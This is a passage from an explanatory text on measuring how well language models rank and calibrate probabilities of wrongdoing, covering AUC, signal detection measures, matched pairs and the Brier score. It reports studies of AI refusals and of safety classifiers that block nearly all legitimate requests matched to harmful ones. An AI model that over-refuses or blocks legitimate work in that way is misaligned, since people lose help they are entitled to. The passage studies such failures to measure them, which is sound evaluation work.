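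Wang and colleagues describe this as a gap between alignment with human judgement and calibration, but the two measurements concern different numbers. The correlation is computed from the model's ratings, and the calibration error from its confidence that each rating is close enough. A model that rated every text 25 points too high would rank them perfectly but never come within 10 points of the human score. Such a mismatch of scales could explain much of the result for hate speech. The study therefore leaves open how well calibrated GPT-5-mini would be if asked for the probability that a text is hateful, though it shows that good calibration on one collection of unpleasant texts is little reason to expect it on another.

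Token probabilities did not solve the problem either. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B on hate speech, averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the rating gave a calibration error of 0.336. Asking the model whether its rating was correct, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", gave an error of 0.750. Wang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of model and method on these texts, and only one had a Brier score below 0.25, the score for always stating a confidence of 0.5.

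### Scale, refusals and wording

The prompt should specify which population the cases come from, as well as the procedure that decides what counts as wrongful. Cruz and colleagues told their models that the people described were US residents surveyed in 2018, because a score can't in general be calibrated to several populations at once. For the fraud model, the prompt might state that auditors have already marked all the payments for review.

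Models use few of the values on a scale of 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested models' confidence in their answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. In each of six models, the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of responses. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of the questions, and 85% of those answers were right. Using only three values in the 200-case example is therefore less artificial than it looks.

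Dai and Wang found that a scale of 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 in all seven models they compared, after allowing for each model's accuracy. The improvement was modest for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. A scale of 0 to 5 was worse than either. It is uncertain whether this result carries over to wrongdoing. The 0 to 20 scale is clearly too coarse when wrongdoing is rare, because its lowest step above zero is 5%, hundreds of times the rate of fraud among European card payments. Asking for odds ("1 in how many?") or using token probabilities would make more sense then. In any setting, a tester should check how often each value occurs before computing a calibration error.

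Some models refuse to give a number, especially for an accusation against a named person. Dropping those cases can distort the test, because refusals may be most common where the conduct is worst. Suppose the model in the 200-case example refused to give a number for 20 of the 85 wrongful cases it would otherwise have put at 0.95. Dropping them would lower the observed share of wrongdoing in that group from 85% to 81% (65 out of 80), although the model's judgement hadn't changed.

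*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals from its main analysis, reports how many there were for each model and condition, and then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer. For probabilities of wrongdoing, the repeat analysis could instead score each refusal according to how the deployed system would handle it. If a refusal leads to no report, it has the same effect as a very low probability, and the tester should score it as one.

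Refusals also depend on the form of the question. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reports valid answers to 71.9% of requests for an exact exchange rate between two outcomes, compared with 92.3% for a question in qualitative terms. A tester may be able to get some of the missing numbers by asking in another form, but should report them separately because the new form may also change the probabilities.

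Prompt wording affects calibration as well as refusals. For LLaMA-2-7b on Latent Hatred, Zhang and colleagues' five prompts produced calibration errors from 0.127 to 0.245, while the AUC stayed between 0.614 and 0.647. When they asked Mixtral to explain its answer instead of choosing a letter, the share of benign statements it flagged fell from about 93% to about 51%. With the lettered prompt on ToxiGen, however, Mixtral flagged none of the benign statements and only 16% of the hateful ones.

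The prompt can change an answer's token probability even when the answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of the same quiz answers after a bare question and after the prompt that had originally produced them. Across five models and four datasets, the average probability was 0.149 with the bare question and 0.732 with the original prompt. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Written confidence had an AUC of 0.702, so it beat token probability under the bare question but not under the original prompt. A claim that one method beats the other may therefore hold only for a particular prompt, and a cut-off set under one prompt may fail under another.

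A reasonable way to test the effect of wording is to run the same labelled cases through several paraphrases of the question and report ranking and calibration for each, not just the best one. If the model chooses between lettered options, the test should also swap the letters. If the model writes its probability as a number, the tester can ask in separate conversations for the probability that the conduct is wrongful and the probability that it is benign. Answers of 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 1.2, so at least one must be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used identities of this kind and often found violations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a related rule on seven frontier models and found that persistent violations were a sign of error.

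Like a test of stability, this check can't replace a comparison with the labels. It is also useless for the token formula, which makes the two probabilities add up to 1 automatically.

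## Measuring whether wrongful cases rank above benign ones

Once every case has a label and a stated probability, a tester can measure how well the probabilities separate wrongful cases from benign ones. The usual method is to pick a cut-off probability and flag every case at or above it. The *hit rate* is the share of wrongful cases flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign cases flagged. Lowering the cut-off adds cases to the flagged group and removes none, so neither rate can fall. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off.

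The model in the 200-case example used only three values, so its curve has four points.

| Cases flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.95 only | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| 0.80 and above | 95% | 55% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Straight lines join the points. If a model's probabilities were unrelated to the labels, its curve would follow the diagonal, apart from chance variation, because any cut-off would flag about the same share of wrongful and benign cases. A model with perfect ranking would reach a hit rate of 100% before its first false alarm.

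The AUC is the area under this curve. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains how to calculate it by cutting the area into vertical strips, multiplying the width of each strip by the average height of its two sides, and adding the results. In the example, this gives 0.15 × 0.425 + 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.975 = 0.8625.

Counting pairs gives the same number, because the area equals the chance that a random wrongful case gets a higher probability than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. The 100 wrongful and 100 benign cases form 10,000 pairs. The wrongful case ranks higher in 7,675 of them: 85 wrongful cases at 0.95 rank above 85 benign cases at lower values (7,225 pairs), and 10 wrongful cases at 0.80 rank above 45 benign cases at 0.60 (450 pairs). Another 1,900 pairs are tied, and the benign case ranks higher in the remaining 425. The AUC is therefore (7,675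 + 950) / 10,000 = 0.8625.

Since only the order within each pair counts, any strictly increasing change to the probabilities leaves the AUC the same. Replacing 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 with the observed shares of 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10 would make the model perfectly calibrated on these cases, and replacing them with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would make it absurd, but the AUC would be 0.8625 each time. Rounding is different because it can merge values. If 0.80 and 0.60 became the same number, the AUC would fall to 0.85. (The resolution term of the Brier score also measures how well a model sorts cases, but it depends on the base rate.)

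The AUC covers every cut-off, including many that nobody would use. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive an identity for a reviewer who can check only part of a collection. In the terms used here, the hit rate averaged over all review budgets, from no files to every file, is

base rate / 2 + (1 − base rate) × AUC.

For the 200 cases this average is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8625, or about 0.68. Reviewing 80% of the files counts as much in the average as reviewing 5%, although few investigators could review 80%. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for finding a model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. In one comparison they couldn't establish a difference in AUC, but when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other. A team with a fixed amount of time should therefore look at the hit rate for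 the number of files it can open as well as the AUC.

### Accuracy at a cut-off

Accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. At a cut-off of 0.5, the example model flags all 200 cases and is right about half of them, no better than chance. At 0.9, with the same probabilities, it flags 100 cases and classifies about 170 of the 200 correctly, or 85%. The model ranks wrongful cases above benign ones fairly well, but its probabilities are too high, so a tester who tried only 0.5, the usual default, would wrongly conclude that it can't tell them apart. Which cut-off to use in practice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

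Another common summary, the F1 score, has the opposite problem of making it look good to flag every case. F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision (the share of flagged cases that are wrongful). Flagging all 200 cases gives a hit rate of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. If two-thirds of the cases were wrongful, flagging everything would score 0.80.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on finding errors in medical notes. F1 reached 0.80 in some of the 240 runs, but balanced accuracy (the average of the share of notes with errors that were flagged and the share of correct notes that were cleared) ranged only from 0.45 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. In 178 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was no higher than 0.6.

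### Sensitivity and criterion

Many systems return only a verdict, which gives one point and no curve. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate ranking ability from readiness to flag at that point, at the price of an assumption. It supposes that the evidence of wrongdoing follows one bell curve in benign cases and another of equal width, centred higher, in wrongful cases. The judge says "wrongful" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

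sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.85) is about 1.036. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, and the criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. When *c* is positive, the judge flags fewer cases than it would with the threshold at the midpoint, and when *c* is negative, it flags more. At a cut-off of 0.9, the example model has *H* = 0.85 and *F* = 0.15, so *d′* is 1.036 + 1.036, or about 2.07, and *c* is 0.

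If the assumption held exactly, moving the cut-off would change *c* but not *d′*. It doesn't hold in the example, where flagging everything at 0.80 and above gives *H* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.55, so *d′* is 1.52 and *c* is −0.89. The model and its ranking are the same, but *d′* has fallen by a quarter because the three clumps of scores don't resemble two equal bell curves. A difference in *d′* between two single points is therefore weaker evidence than a difference in AUC.

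Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when models decide to act. On an existing test of whether to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma seldom called the tool even when it should have (*c* = +0.76), while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have (*c* = −0.64). Making both models more likely to call the tool would therefore improve Gemma's decisions but worsen Phi's.

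A criterion calculated this way depends on the mix of examples in the test, so Dong and colleagues built a test with a fixed zero point. Each of its 1,880 questions describes an object in some state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A humidifier suits a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. Combining each tool with each room gives four questions that require the same knowledge, two of which should be answered "Yes" and two "No". Each question has a score for the evidence in favor of acting, calculated as how much closer the tool brings the object to its normal state. If a room is two steps too dry, a humidifier that adds two steps scores +2, while a dehumidifier that removes three leaves the room five steps away and scores −3. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's rate of "Yes" answers against this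 score. The slope of the curve is the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses one half is the criterion.

Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 said "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. The researchers reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?") and found that a preference for the word "No" explained most of the apparent caution in 4 of 16 models.

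The researchers could also move the criterion separately. Adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of the earlier Mistral release raised its rate of tool calls on the existing test from 37% to 55% and moved *c* from +0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three points. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had such a pattern added. The criterion shifted on six other tests, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.02 on the five where they could calculate it. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity on their own test and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other tests.

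The evidence concerns humidifiers and software tools, mostly in fairly small models with reasoning switched off. The fitted criteria are also rough, because in 9 of the 21 models the rate of "Yes" answers never reached one half, so the crossing point had to be extrapolated. A model's criterion on the researchers' test did not correlate with its criterion on the tool-calling test, so nobody could use it to predict how readily a model will accuse people. Still, it seems likely that an intervention could also make a model flag conduct as wrongful less often, or more often, without improving its ranking of cases.

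Some interventions change both the criterion and discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, acts like the rewards that make human observers more or less cautious. Cacioli warned that the comparison might fail because temperature changes the answers themselves as well as the confidence in them, and it did. In 168,000 trials with three models on factual questions, raising the temperature shifted the criterion but also increased the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

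### A defence lawyer that makes a model more lenient

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that models predict guilt too often because the court documents they learn from present the facts as the prosecution does. Their system decides in turn whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each stage, the model gives a first judgement, writes objections in the role of a defence lawyer, and then decides again. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

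Jeong and Lee report the share of innocent defendants found guilty (*F*) and the share of guilty defendants acquitted (1 − *H*). The table adds *d′* and *c*, calculated from those shares, for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The ELAM and CAIL collections contain innocent cases made by rewriting other cases, while the Korean collection contains real acquittals. For ELAM and CAIL, the rows without a lawyer show results with only the lawyer removed. Jeong and Lee give no such figures for the Korean cases, so the comparison there is with a simpler system that also differs in other ways.

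| Collection and system | Innocent found guilty | Guilty acquitted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAM, no lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% | 2.34 | −0.88 |
| ELAM, with lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% | 1.52 | −0.03 |
| CAIL, no lawyer | 27.9% | 37.1% | 0.92 | +0.13 |
| CAIL, with lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% | 1.66 | +0.41 |
| Korean cases, simpler system | 84.5% | 10.0% | 0.27 | −1.15 |
| Korean cases, with lawyer | 16.7% | 31.3% | 1.45 | +0.24 |

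On ELAM, the lawyer made the system more lenient, with no sign that it got better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Jeong and Lee likewise write that the lawyer "shifts where the decision boundary sits". The lawyer may have changed only the system's cut-off. Although the fall in *d′* from 2.34 to 1.52 suggests that the system got worse at separating the two groups, a change of cut-off alone lowered *d′* to the same value in the 200-case example.

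On CAIL, by contrast, adding the lawyer reduced both kinds of error. Moving along a single ROC curve can't do that, so the evidence of improvement there doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumption. Sensitivity also rose on the Korean cases, from almost zero, though the lawyer may not account for all of the increase. The ELAM result is therefore a reason not to judge a system by its false accusations alone, but it doesn't show that defence lawyers never improve discrimination.

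Adding the lawyer to a model that Jeong and Lee had already trained on artificial innocent cases gave a more extreme result. On ELAM, the combination convicted only 0.4% of innocent defendants, the lowest rate in the ablation, but it also convicted only 0.4% of guilty defendants, so its *d′* was 0. Without the lawyer, the same trained model convicted 83% of the innocent defendants in the Korean cases and only 50% of the guilty ones. Its *d′* was about −0.95, so reversing every verdict would have improved it.

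### Matched pairs and pooled AUC

A matched pair is two cases that are alike except for the fact that makes one wrongful and the other benign. Testers can report how often the wrongful case gets the higher probability, again counting each tie as half a win. This *win rate* compares each wrongful case only with its own partner, while the pooled AUC compares it with every benign case in the collection.

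Suppose a model gives 0.1 to a benign purchase and 0.3 to its wrongful counterpart, and gives 0.5 to a benign medical decision and 0.7 to its wrongful counterpart. The wrongful case ranks higher in both pairs, so the win rate is 1. Pooling the cases adds two comparisons across fields. The wrongful medical decision scores above the benign purchase, but the wrongful purchase, at 0.3, scores below the benign medical decision, at 0.5. Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. No single cut-off separates the wrongful cases from the benign ones. At 0.4, for example, the model would clear both purchases and flag both medical decisions.

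*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studies hazard detection on construction sites using 355 pairs of images. It sorts each pair into one of four outcomes at the cut-off: both right, both flagged, both cleared, or reversed. This is useful because a model that flags both members of a pair needs a different remedy from one that clears both.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found a gap like the one in the example when testing safety classifiers on requests to an AI model. Each classifier computed its score from a language model's internal activity rather than from a probability the model stated. Five classifiers had AUCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests. Schwarz then applied them to 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The classifier for Llama 3.1 8B ordered 58 of the 70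 pairs correctly, a win rate of 0.829, but its pooled AUC was only 0.701. At the cut-off carried over from the ordinary collections, it blocked all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 legitimate ones, but none of the 250 harmless requests in a standard test of excessive caution.

Choosing new cut-offs on the matched pairs still left the average of the two error rates at 23% to 33% across the five classifiers. Classifiers trained directly on labelled pairs did much better, with AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 for the three models tested. The models' internal activity therefore contained the information needed to tell wrongful cases from benign ones, and the original classifiers had mostly learned something else, perhaps the topic. AUC also depends heavily on the benign cases in the collection, so an AUC of 0.998 against unrelated harmless requests is little evidence that a model can distinguish fraud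 from an honest payment that looks like it.

Work on grammar helps explain why pairs are easier. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that the probability a model gives a sentence depends on both its grammar and how likely its message is. Two versions of one sentence share a message, so comparing them mostly isolates the grammar. Across unrelated sentences, differences in message can outweigh differences in grammar. In their tests, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs, but the AUC across all sentences pooled together never exceeded 0.75. Similarly, a stated probability of wrongdoing may depend on both the field and the deciding fact, and a matched pair holds the field constant.

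Critics of pair tests for grammar object that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues reply that a model's probability for a sentence was never supposed to measure grammar alone. This reply is weaker for wrongdoing, because a stated probability that conduct is wrongful is supposed to mean the same thing in every field.

The pooled AUC can also be higher than the win rate on matched pairs. Suppose a model ignores the deciding fact and gives 0.2 to every purchase and 0.8 to every medical decision. If 10 of 100 purchases and 90 of 100 medical decisions are wrongful, its pooled AUC is 0.90, but every matched pair would tie, giving a win rate of 0.5. An investigator with a mixed pile of files might still find the model useful, though a doctor accused because of her field would have good reason to object. The pooled AUC better measures how well a model sorts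 a mixed collection, while the win rate better measures whether it responds to the fact that makes the conduct wrongful.

### Ties and small samples

Models often repeat the same few probabilities, so the treatment of ties can greatly affect the score. In the 200-case example, 19% of pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half a success gives 0.8625, counting it as a failure gives 0.7675, and leaving ties out gives 0.948. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* counts a pair as correct only if the hazardous image gets the strictly higher score. Under that rule, a model that gave the same number to both members of every pair would score 0 instead of 0.5. Schwarz avoids the ambiguity by reporting the numbers of correct, wrong and tied pairs separately.

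Ties also make a ranking less useful. If 100 cases are tied at 0.95, an investigator with time for only 50 files can't use the ranking to choose among them, and a random choice would find about 42 or 43 wrongful cases. Yes-or-no verdicts are the extreme case because they sort all cases into only two groups.

An AUC from a small test is uncertain, and the number of pairs makes it look more precise than it is. The 10,000 pairs in the example come from only 200 cases, each of which appears in 100 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.003. Hanley and McNeil's formula, one of several methods listed in *Rapid and Robust Identification of Sepsis Using SeptiCyte RAPID*, gives about 0.026. The following 95% intervals use that formula and assume an AUC of 0.8625 throughout.

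| Wrongful cases | Benign cases | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

Adding thousands of benign cases hardly narrows the interval around an estimate of discrimination if only 20 cases are wrongful. Where wrongdoing is rare, even a large collection may contain too few wrongful cases to measure discrimination well.

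The bootstrap is a common alternative to a formula. The tester draws a new sample of cases from the original one, allowing repeats, and calculates the AUC, then does this thousands of times to see how much the AUC varies. With matched pairs, the tester should draw whole pairs, as Schwarz did. Llama got 58 of 70 pairs right, and Schwarz's bootstrap gave a 95% interval of 0.743 to 0.914 for its win rate.

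To compare two models or prompts, a tester should run both on the same cases and bootstrap the difference, because cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) uses this method for predictions about cancer patients, with 2,000 resamples for each of 11 cancers. It treats two strategies as different if the 95% interval for the combined difference in AUC excludes zero, and as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within 0.03 of zero. An interval from −0.08 to +0.10 meets neither condition, because either strategy could be substantially better.

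## Measuring calibration and splitting the Brier score

The model in the 200-case example ranks cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.8625. A calibration test assesses the size of its stated probabilities rather than their order. The results are usually shown in a *reliability diagram*, which plots the observed share of wrongful cases against the stated probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal line where the two are equal.

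In the example, the observed share is 0.85 at a stated probability of 0.95, 0.20 at 0.80, and 0.10 at 0.60. All three points lie below the diagonal, by 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50 respectively, so the model's probabilities of wrongdoing are too high at every value it uses. The left half of the diagram is empty because the model never gave a probability below 0.60. The points rise from left to right, as they should for a model that ranks well, but most of the rise comes between 0.80 and 0.95. Testers often add a bar chart underneath to show how many cases each point represents, since a point based on three cases is weak evidence.

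The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases. Let *N* be the total number of cases, and let *k* number the groups of cases that share a stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ cases, a stated probability *p*ₖ and an observed share of wrongful cases *s*ₖ. Then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*p*ₖ − *s*ₖ|,

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. For the 200 cases this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.325. Because every point lies on the same side of the diagonal, 0.325 is also the gap between the average stated probability, 0.825, and the base rate, 0.5.

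The ECE is easy to explain but a poor target, since the judge who gives 0.5 to all 200 cases has an ECE of zero. The Brier score doesn't have this weakness.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the label:

Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²,

with the sum now running over individual cases and *y* equal to 1 for a wrongful case and 0 for a benign one. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the labels are, because every difference is one half.

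Because the Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score, which is the best. Suppose 70% of payments of a certain kind are fraudulent. A model that states *p* for all of them has an expected score of (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3, which is 0.21 at *p* = 0.7, 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.30 at *p* = 1. If the score used the absolute difference instead of the square, the expected score would be 0.42 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.30 at *p* = 1, so overstating the probability would improve it. Statisticians call a score *proper* if no other number has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper*, as the Brier score is, if every other number has a worse one.

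### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into a part for calibration, a part for sorting and a part that depends only on the base rate. His derivation was long, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a short proof that uses one step twice.

Take a case in group *k* with label *y*. Its error is the distance from the label to the group's observed share plus the distance from that share to the stated probability:

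*y* − *p*ₖ = (*y* − *s*ₖ) + (*s*ₖ − *p*ₖ).

Squaring both sides gives

(*y* − *p*ₖ)² = (*y* − *s*ₖ)² + (*s*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² + 2(*y* − *s*ₖ)(*s*ₖ − *p*ₖ).

The last part, the cross term, sums to zero over the cases in the group. Its second factor, *s*ₖ − *p*ₖ, is the same for every case, and the differences *y* − *s*ₖ add up to zero because *s*ₖ is the average of the labels. In the group at 0.80, for instance, the 10 wrongful cases contribute 1 − 0.2 each, for a total of 8, and the 40 benign cases contribute 0 − 0.2 each, for a total of −8.

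Within a group, the average of (*y* − *s*ₖ)² is *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ), the variance of the labels. Averaging over all the groups therefore gives

Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ) + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*p*ₖ − *s*ₖ)².

Now let *r* be the base rate and apply the same step to the distance between a label and the base rate, *y* − *r* = (*y* − *s*ₖ) + (*s*ₖ − *r*). The cross term vanishes for the same reason, since *s*ₖ − *r* is constant within a group. The average of (*y* − *r*)² over all cases is *r*(1 − *r*), so

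*r*(1 − *r*) = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ) + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*s*ₖ − *r*)².

Solving this for the sum that contains *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ), and putting the result into the equation for the Brier score, gives Murphy's formula:

Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*p*ₖ − *s*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*s*ₖ − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The *reliability term* is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The name is misleading because the term is zero for a calibrated model and grows with miscalibration. Merkle and Hartman (2018) suggest "miscalibration" instead in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. The *resolution term* is the average squared distance of the points from a horizontal line at the base rate. It is zero if every group has the same share of wrongful cases, and its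 maximum is the uncertainty term, reached when every group is entirely wrongful or entirely benign. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes it as the variance of the stated probabilities after recalibration to the observed shares. The *uncertainty term* is the same for every model tested on the same cases.

### The 200 cases worked through

The table gives the squared distances for each group in the example, where the base rate is 0.5.

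| Stated probability | Cases | Observed share | Squared distance from stated probability | Squared distance from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.1225 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Weighted average | 200 | 0.50 | 0.1575 | 0.12375 |

The reliability term is 0.1575, the resolution term is 0.12375, and the uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.1575 − 0.12375 + 0.25 = 0.28375.

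Adding up the squared errors directly gives the same result. At 0.95, the 85 wrongful cases contribute 0.0025 each and the 15 benign ones 0.9025 each, for a total of 13.75. At 0.80, the 10 wrongful cases contribute 0.04 each and the 40 benign ones 0.64 each, for a total of 26. At 0.60, the 5 wrongful cases contribute 0.16 each and the 45 benign ones 0.36 each, for a total of 17. Dividing the sum, 56.75, by the 200 cases gives 0.28375.

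A judge who always says 0.5 gets a better score, 0.25, without sorting the cases at all. The model scores worse because its miscalibration adds more to its Brier score (0.1575) than its sorting subtracts (0.12375). More than half of the miscalibration term comes from the 50 cases at 0.80, although there are twice as many cases at 0.95.

Professional forecasts also sometimes score worse than a constant forecast. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, during the 2016 rainy season. The forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which they describe as world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. The Centre's forecasts separated rainy days from dry ones better than two of the three rival methods did,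 but this discrimination lowered their score by only 0.044, while miscalibration raised it by 0.066.

### Low scores and good calibration

A judge can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists taking a low score as a sign of good calibration among five common errors in clinical research. The judge Kahneman described, who gives 0.6 to every event that happens and 0.4 to every event that doesn't, has a Brier score of 0.16 and an ECE of 0.4. On a balanced set, a judge who always says 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of zero. Kahneman's judge gets the lower Brier score, despite much worse calibration, because he perfectly separates the events that happen from those that don't.

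Hoessly's simulations provide a less artificial example. In one set of simulated medical risks, a model that stated every patient's true risk had a median Brier score of 0.168. In another, where most outcomes were easier to predict, a model that overstated the risks by 10 percentage points scored 0.064. In both sets, overstating the risks by 10 points raised the score by only 0.01, the square of 0.1. The difference between the two sets was about ten times as large and was not caused by the quality of the predictions.

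The problem is worst when wrongdoing is rare. About one European card payment in 6,500 is fraudulent. A model that gave every payment a 1% chance of fraud would overstate the risk by a factor of about 65, yet its Brier score would be about 0.00025, which looks excellent to a reader who sees no other figure. A model that gave every payment the true rate would score about 0.00015.

A Brier score therefore means little without the uncertainty term beside it. Two models' scores are comparable if they were tested on the same cases, because they then share that term, but scores from collections with different base rates aren't. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies Murphy's decomposition to a language model's forecasts on prediction markets, compares models only on the questions that both answered and bootstraps the difference between their squared errors. Even on the same cases,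 total scores don't show whether a model is ahead because of its calibration or its resolution. Merkle and Hartman point out that if two models have equal scores, the one with better calibration must have lower resolution. The separate terms are needed to identify which model that is.

### Resolution and AUC

Papers that report Murphy's terms often describe resolution as a measure of discrimination, and it is related to AUC. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a comparison of solar flare forecasts, AUC was strongly associated with a close relative of the resolution term but only weakly with the Brier score itself. But resolution and AUC can also diverge completely.

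Resolution ignores the direction of the ranking. Subtracting every stated probability in the 200-case example from 1 gives 0.05 to the group with 85 wrongful cases and 0.20 and 0.40 to the other two. The groups and their observed shares stay the same, so the resolution term is still 0.12375. The AUC falls from 0.8625 to 0.1375 because the model now ranks wrongful cases below benign ones. The reliability term reflects the error, rising from 0.1575 to 0.3425. In Prati and Johari's extreme case, a model that states 0 for every event that happens and 1 for every event that doesn't has the highest possible resolution.

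Resolution, unlike AUC, also depends on the base rate. Suppose the model from the example is tested on many more benign cases but still gives a probability of 0.95 to 15% of them, 0.80 to 40% and 0.60 to 45%.

| Wrongful cases | Benign cases | AUC | Uncertainty | Resolution | Resolution as a share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.8625 | 0.25 | 0.124 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 900 | 0.8625 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 26% |
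| 100 | 9,900 | 0.8625 | 0.0099 | 0.00036 | 4% |

The model is equally good at ranking a wrongful case above a benign one in all three rows. In the last row, though, only about 5% of the cases in the group at 0.95 are wrongful. Being in that group raises the odds of wrongdoing more than fivefold, from 1:99 to about 1:17, but the grouping as a whole removes only 4% of the uncertainty. AUC is more useful for describing ranking ability across settings with different base rates, provided that the cases of each kind stay similar, while resolution is more useful for describing how much the grouping reduces uncertainty in the collection at hand.

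The split also depends on how cases are grouped. If a model gives every case a different number, each group contains one case, and its observed share is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and reliability equals the whole Brier score, as Prati and Johari note. A random number generator that never repeated a number would get the same perfect resolution as an infallible judge. The formula is informative only when each group contains a fair number of cases.

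### Reading the terms as differences between scores

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* explains Murphy's terms another way, by comparing three sets of probabilities for the same cases: the stated probabilities, the recalibrated ones (each replaced by the observed share in its group) and a constant equal to the base rate. In the example, these have the following Brier scores.

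| Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As stated: 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.28375 |
| Recalibrated: 0.85, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.12625 |
| Constant: 0.50 | 0.25 |

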